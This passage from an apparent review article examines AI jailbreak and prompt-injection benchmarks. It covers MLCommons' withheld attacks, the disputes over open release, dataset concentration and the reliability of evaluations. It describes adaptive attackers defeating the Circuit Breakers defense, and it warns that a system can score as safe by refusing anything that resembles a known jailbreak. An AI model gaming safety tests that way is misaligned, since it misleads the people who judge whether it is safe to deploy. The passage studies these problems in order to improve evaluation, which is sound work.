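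The judge's accuracy in the actual test is therefore unknown. If the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged were eight or nine percentage points higher under attack, that alone would produce a gap of about 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ with and without an attack, and warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

### Three systems that did better under attack

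Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, all in the larger group, gave unsafe responses less often under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Some attacks disguise a request in code, and a system that can't decode it may give a harmless answer. The judge may miss harmful content if the response is also in code. The systems may be truly robust, or they may recognize the look of a known jailbreak and refuse it whatever it contains. The results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

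Chance could also explain a small gap in either direction. With 264 plain requests and an unsafe rate of about 11%, the 95% confidence interval for one system's baseline extends nearly four percentage points each way.

Refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak could make a system seem much safer than it is. A system that gives unsafe responses to 15% of plain requests but refuses every prompt that resembles a known jailbreak would have a Resilience Gap of −15 points, an excellent result, even if an unfamiliar jailbreak worked every time. Developers could train a system to do this without seeing the hidden prompts, because all the attacks came from existing sources. Withholding the attacks' names conceals only which known attacks are in the test. The 264 plain requests also came from a public practice set of about 12,000, although MLCommons intends to use private ones in future.

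One way to check would be to put harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. A system that refused them would be reacting to the jailbreak itself. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by the jailbreak and refusals triggered by the request.

### The dispute over open release

In support of withholding attacks, Maple and colleagues cite a finding that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. It comes from BenchRisk, a rating system that McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, applied to 26 benchmarks. The raters listed ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users, estimated how serious each was, and gave credit for precautions. For example, they assigned a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a test as often as they like, with an assumed likelihood of 1. Restricting such runs reduces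 the likelihood by 0.7:

risk without the restriction = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

risk with the restriction = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

credit = 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56

MLCommons's general safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. None of the others scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because BenchRisk gives credit for secrecy, so public benchmarks are bound to score badly. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly AI systems had overtaken people on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they considered the sample far too small for any conclusion. Several of the researchers, including McGregor, also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. AdvBench, HarmBench and AgentDojo weren't among the 26 benchmarks.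 PIGuard's training data is better evidence that developers train on public attack benchmarks.

The risk of misuse depends on what a release would add to what attackers already have. Attacks that still work on commercial products could help criminals immediately. MLCommons used attacks that were already known, and Zhang and colleagues considered it safe to release JBDistill's code because its attack programs were already public. But MLCommons had also found the most effective settings for each attack. Publishing those settings would save attackers some work, and nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model to repair it.

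The main argument for open release is that other people can repeat the tests and find mistakes. For this reason, JailbreakBench requires open attack data with each submission. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could correct AgentDojo's scoring only because they had its code.

MLCommons's rules excluded any model that had helped to create the attacks, but the team discovered after the test that one of the eight systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had been used to generate prompts for one of the attacks. Maple and colleagues disclosed the mistake, which outsiders would have had trouble finding, and kept the result. Approved auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. The one review that Maple and colleagues describe was by a member organization of MLCommons.

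Withholding strong attacks can also give other developers false confidence, because they have to test with public attacks such as Prompt Siren, which did worse than Kurakin and colleagues' unreleased attacker. McGregor and colleagues accept that a downloadable benchmark may speed up research. They recommend confidentiality mainly for benchmarks used for real-world decisions, such as whether a system is safe to deploy. This distinction is reasonable, but companies often report their commercial products' scores on research benchmarks, so the same test may serve both purposes.

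### Secret attacks and adaptive attacks

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways that information about the answers can inflate a score, and concludes that a private test set prevents only one, training on the test items themselves. A model may still have trained on the sources that the items came from, or on so many similar items that it recognizes the pattern. Published jailbreaks could inflate scores on a secret jailbreak test in either of these ways. Two outside coders applied the five categories to 41 model reports and evaluation papers. They often disagreed about individual entries, but found no document that addressed all five.

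A secret attack set is still fixed. Unlike AutoDojo from Ma and colleagues, the MLCommons benchmark does not revise its attacks when a system resists them. People in a live competition adapt because they see how the model responds and try again. But Gray Swan's contest tested only the models, since the organizers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, and the benchmark made from the contest's winning attacks is static.

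JBDistill's results show how misleading a static test can be, even when its prompts are new. Its top-ranked model was a version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers, the defense that acts on a model's internal states. Only 7.0% of the prompts worked on this model, and 5.6% after Zhang and colleagues regenerated the benchmark without using any Llama models. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded against Circuit Breakers in every case.

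## Whether benchmarks narrow a field, from studies of research practice

Withholding or regenerating attacks can make a defense's score more trustworthy, but finding out whether researchers are neglecting other kinds of attack requires looking at what the whole community works on. Most of the relevant studies are about machine learning in general. For these, researchers counted which datasets people use and interviewed some of those people.

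### Concentration on a few datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets. Its data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that volunteers and automatic searches kept up to date. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers, which used 2,063 datasets for 133 tasks such as face recognition.

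For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality. For n datasets with x₁ to xₙ uses and an average of m uses each,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every i and j) / (2n²m)

They then multiplied G by n/(n − 1), because G comes out too low when there are few datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and close to 1 if nearly everyone uses the same one. The median task in 2020 scored 0.60. A task with four datasets would get that score if researchers used them 24, 10, 4 and 2 times.

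Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on how the statistical model was specified. This exception matters because jailbreaks and prompt injection are attacks on language models, although the data ends before research on either grew quickly.

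A shortage of datasets doesn't explain the concentration. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets used were made for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of uses. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

These are correlations, and Koch and colleagues did not treat all concentration as harmful. A community has to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is good, and some data is too expensive or too private for most laboratories to collect.

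The Gini coefficient also measures how unevenly researchers use datasets, not how many they use. Suppose researchers use four datasets ten times each, and then also try six new ones once each. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.52, even though they have added datasets and dropped none. The study therefore shows that use became less even, which is a weaker finding than its abstract's claim of "fewer and fewer datasets".

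### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Concentration on a few benchmarks would do little harm if any reasonable benchmark favored the same methods. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested this by recalculating the rankings of existing models from their published scores, with some tasks left out.

SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, averages a model's scores on eight tasks. Using only four of the eight gives 70 possible versions of the test. Of about 55 models, six came first in at least one version, and the 70 versions produced almost 60 different top-three rankings. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner was not the best model on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list.

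This is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects rankings, because the models and their scores stayed the same and only that choice changed. The rankings of fifteen prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo were also unrelated, but there the inputs came from different sources as well.

The study by Dehghani and colleagues offers limited evidence about how benchmarks affect what researchers do next. They argue that methods suited to the accepted tasks attract more work and tuning, which makes them look better still. They point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models had used GLUE. This shows how dominant GLUE was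 among successful papers, but not whether different tasks would have led researchers to a different design, because there is no comparison case.

### Benchmarking and monoculture

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make the most ambitious claim, that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to AI. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field.

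AI researchers worked from the 1950s to the 1980s without an agreed way to measure progress. Benchmarking arrived with the DARPA speech-recognition contests, which later served as a model for the intrusion detection evaluations. In 1987 DARPA tested a system of hand-written linguistic rules against a statistical model that, according to one of its builders, linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then by more the following year, so in this case a benchmark brought an unfashionable approach into the field.

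For the next 25 years, several families of methods competed on shared benchmarks, and each was popular at times. This changed in 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics processors won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and researchers learned that larger networks and datasets reliably raised scores. Other methods gained much less from the new hardware. If benchmarking were enough to produce a monoculture, one should have appeared much sooner.

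Koch and Peterson attribute the narrowing to computing power, data and the growing influence of large companies, as well as to benchmarking. In their account, benchmarks made it safest for a researcher to take the current leader and improve it slightly, and cheap computation ensured that the leader was always a neural network. The interviews support this. A scientist at Apple called adding data and computation the "path of least resistance", because the improvement is guaranteed. But Koch and Peterson had no comparison group, such as a field with the same hardware and no benchmarks, so they can't say how much benchmarking narrowed the research. Some of the narrowing may also have been a sensible response to a method that worked better.

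The studies of research practice also looked at whether methods narrow, whereas critics of attack benchmarks worry mostly that the range of threats will narrow. The closest parallel in security is probably RobustBench, where the leading entries were mostly variants of one kind of adversarial training.

### Reviews of security papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from ten years of leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three.

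Several of these mistakes also appear in the history of attack benchmarks. One is relying on accidental patterns in the data, which Arp and colleagues found in 20% of the papers. Their example is a detector that learns which network addresses the attacks came from, as the one-byte detector did on the DARPA data. Another mistake is letting information about the test influence a system's design. Arp and colleagues warn that this happens gradually with any well-known public dataset, even if nobody trains on the test portion, because researchers learn what the data looks like. They recommend adding an experiment on more recent data.

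Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *Chasing Shadows*. Three of them had also worked on the earlier review. The team examined 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half studied the security or safety of language models, and the others used language models for jobs such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of those found.

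| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least in part or probably |
| --- | --- |
| Not identifying the exact model version | 86% |
| Test data that may have been in the model's training data | 65% |
| Applying results from one model to others without testing them | 47% |
| Trusting labels from a language model without checking them | 21% |

The finding that no paper was free of pitfalls is less alarming than it sounds, because much of it comes from papers leaving out the exact model version. That omission can still matter, since two papers that report the same attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo may not be comparable if they tested different versions. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 kinds of attack against two versions, the success rates were 4.6% and 16.1%. The figure for training data also depends partly on the reviewers' judgment of what was likely. In more than half of those cases, they had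 no direct evidence of an overlap, only reasons to suspect one, such as the test set being public before the model's training cutoff.

Both reviews show that weak evaluation is common even at selective conferences, but neither shows that benchmarks caused it or measures narrowing. None of the nine pitfalls in the later review concerns reusing known attacks or studying too few threat models. Neither team counted how many defense papers rely on AdvBench, HarmBench or AgentDojo, which would be the most useful figure. Similar counts exist for older topics. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 intrusion detection papers, and Gilmer and colleagues found fifty or more papers that used the small-change rule. Each count describes only one period, so it doesn't show whether the range of research shrank.

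### The case for shared tests

Much of the case for benchmarks comes from the same studies. Koch and colleagues note that a wealthy institution can pay to collect and label a dataset, and anyone can then take part. A shared score also lets outsiders prove a point, as the builders of the statistical speech recognizer did, without first winning over the field's senior figures. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" before its ImageNet results, and that without such benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to accept it.

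Despite their criticism, Dehghani and colleagues don't recommend abandoning standard tests. They describe research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, where researchers have more freedom to choose datasets and scoring. Researchers can then pick a test that suits their method, perhaps without meaning to. A standard test makes this harder, and RobustBench showed that a common procedure could catch many inflated claims about image defenses.

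Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". They shouldn't have worked, he argues, because machine-learning researchers put the test data on the internet, while statisticians would have kept it locked away. The best evidence that they did work is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the original. They paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, then retested models from about a decade of research.

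| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test, far more than chance could explain with 10,000 images. The newest models lost slightly less than AlexNet, the 2012 winner. If years of tuning on the old test had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their designers could build on everyone else's results. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test came with about 1.1 additional points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidate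 photographs.

### Why an adversary changes this

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out sufficient conditions for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of future performance. The test data must be independent of the models, each item must be an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough items. The ImageNet retest came close to meeting these conditions, partly because the people who uploaded the new photographs weren't trying to fool PNASNet.

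An attacker who studies a defense before choosing an input breaks the first two conditions. The inputs then depend on the defense, so each defense faces a different distribution of inputs and the old ranking may not hold.

Suppose two email filters are tested on a benchmark in which 95% of the attacks are familiar and 5% are unusual. Filter A lets through 1% of the familiar attacks and 80% of the unusual ones. Filter B lets through 20% of each.

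| Attacks | Filter A lets through | Filter B lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original benchmark | 5% | 20% |
| New sample with the same mix | about 5% | about 20% |
| Attacker who uses only the unusual kind | 80% | 20% |

A retest in the style of Recht and colleagues would confirm that A is better, however large the sample, but an attacker who tried both kinds of attack would soon find that A is much worse. Circuit Breakers is a real example. It did very well on both editions of JBDistill's prompts, but an adaptive attacker defeated it every time.

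Rankings sometimes stay the same under new attacks. The top image classifiers on RobustBench lost almost no accuracy under other attacks within the same perturbation limits. But security researchers have to use new attacks to show that a ranking is stable, and can't rely on the evidence from ImageNet.

### Other causes of narrow research

If researchers do study too few threats, the cause may be something other than benchmarks, such as limited computing power. A static test on 50 AdvBench requests takes little compute, while a single GCG attack can take 256,000 queries, so a small laboratory might choose the static test even if no reviewer asked for it. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of serious work, which favors large laboratories and leaves simple ideas untested. The argument is about incentives in machine learning generally,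 and Diaz-Rodriguez does not measure how many ideas researchers drop.

Publication incentives are harder to separate from benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues describe reviewers who reject a method because its authors didn't test it on a particular dataset or didn't get the best score there. In such cases, pressure to publish becomes pressure to use the benchmark and score well on it. But researchers who need to publish frequently would probably favor safe, incremental projects under any system of evaluation. Companies also have commercial incentives. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks AI developers highlight serve more to position products in the market than to evaluate them scientifically.

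In security, the most important alternative explanation may be that harm is hard to define. Programs can score pixel changes and stolen emails far more easily than dangerous advice or subtle deception. Researchers and benchmark builders both have good reason to avoid problems they can't score. The topics with popular benchmarks would then also get the most research, even if the benchmarks had no influence. The small-change rule, which is older than the attack libraries, fits this explanation.

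### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would start with a count of the attack goals and threat models in defense papers, year by year, beginning well before the benchmark appeared. The Gini coefficient would be a poor summary for the reason given earlier. A better one is the effective number of threat models:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of papers on each threat model)

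It equals 4 if researchers divide their work equally among four threat models. In the earlier example, where researchers added six rarely used datasets to four popular ones, it rises from 4 to 5.2, whereas the Gini coefficient suggested greater concentration.

The count would also need a comparison topic with similar growth, costs and publishing habits but no dominant benchmark. Suppose the share of papers that test at least one threat outside the leading benchmark falls from 60% to 30% after the benchmark becomes popular, and the share testing equally uncommon threats in the comparison topic falls from 55% to 45% over the same years. Then

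estimated effect = (30 − 60) − (45 − 55) = −20 percentage points

This estimate assumes that the two topics would have changed by the same amount without the benchmark. That is a strong assumption, since people may build benchmarks for topics that are already settling on one problem.

Two other comparisons would avoid part of this difficulty. One is to follow researchers after a popular dataset disappears for reasons unrelated to their work, as happened when the face-recognition dataset MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn in a dispute over privacy. If the range of their projects widened, the dataset had probably been narrowing their research. The other is an experiment in which conference organizers tell a random half of reviewers not to mark a defense paper down for omitting the standard benchmark if it includes a well-justified test of its own. The organizers could then compare which papers each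 half accepts and what authors submit in later years.

Any of these could show that the research had narrowed. Finding out whether that did any harm would also require comparing the threats in the papers with records of real attacks.
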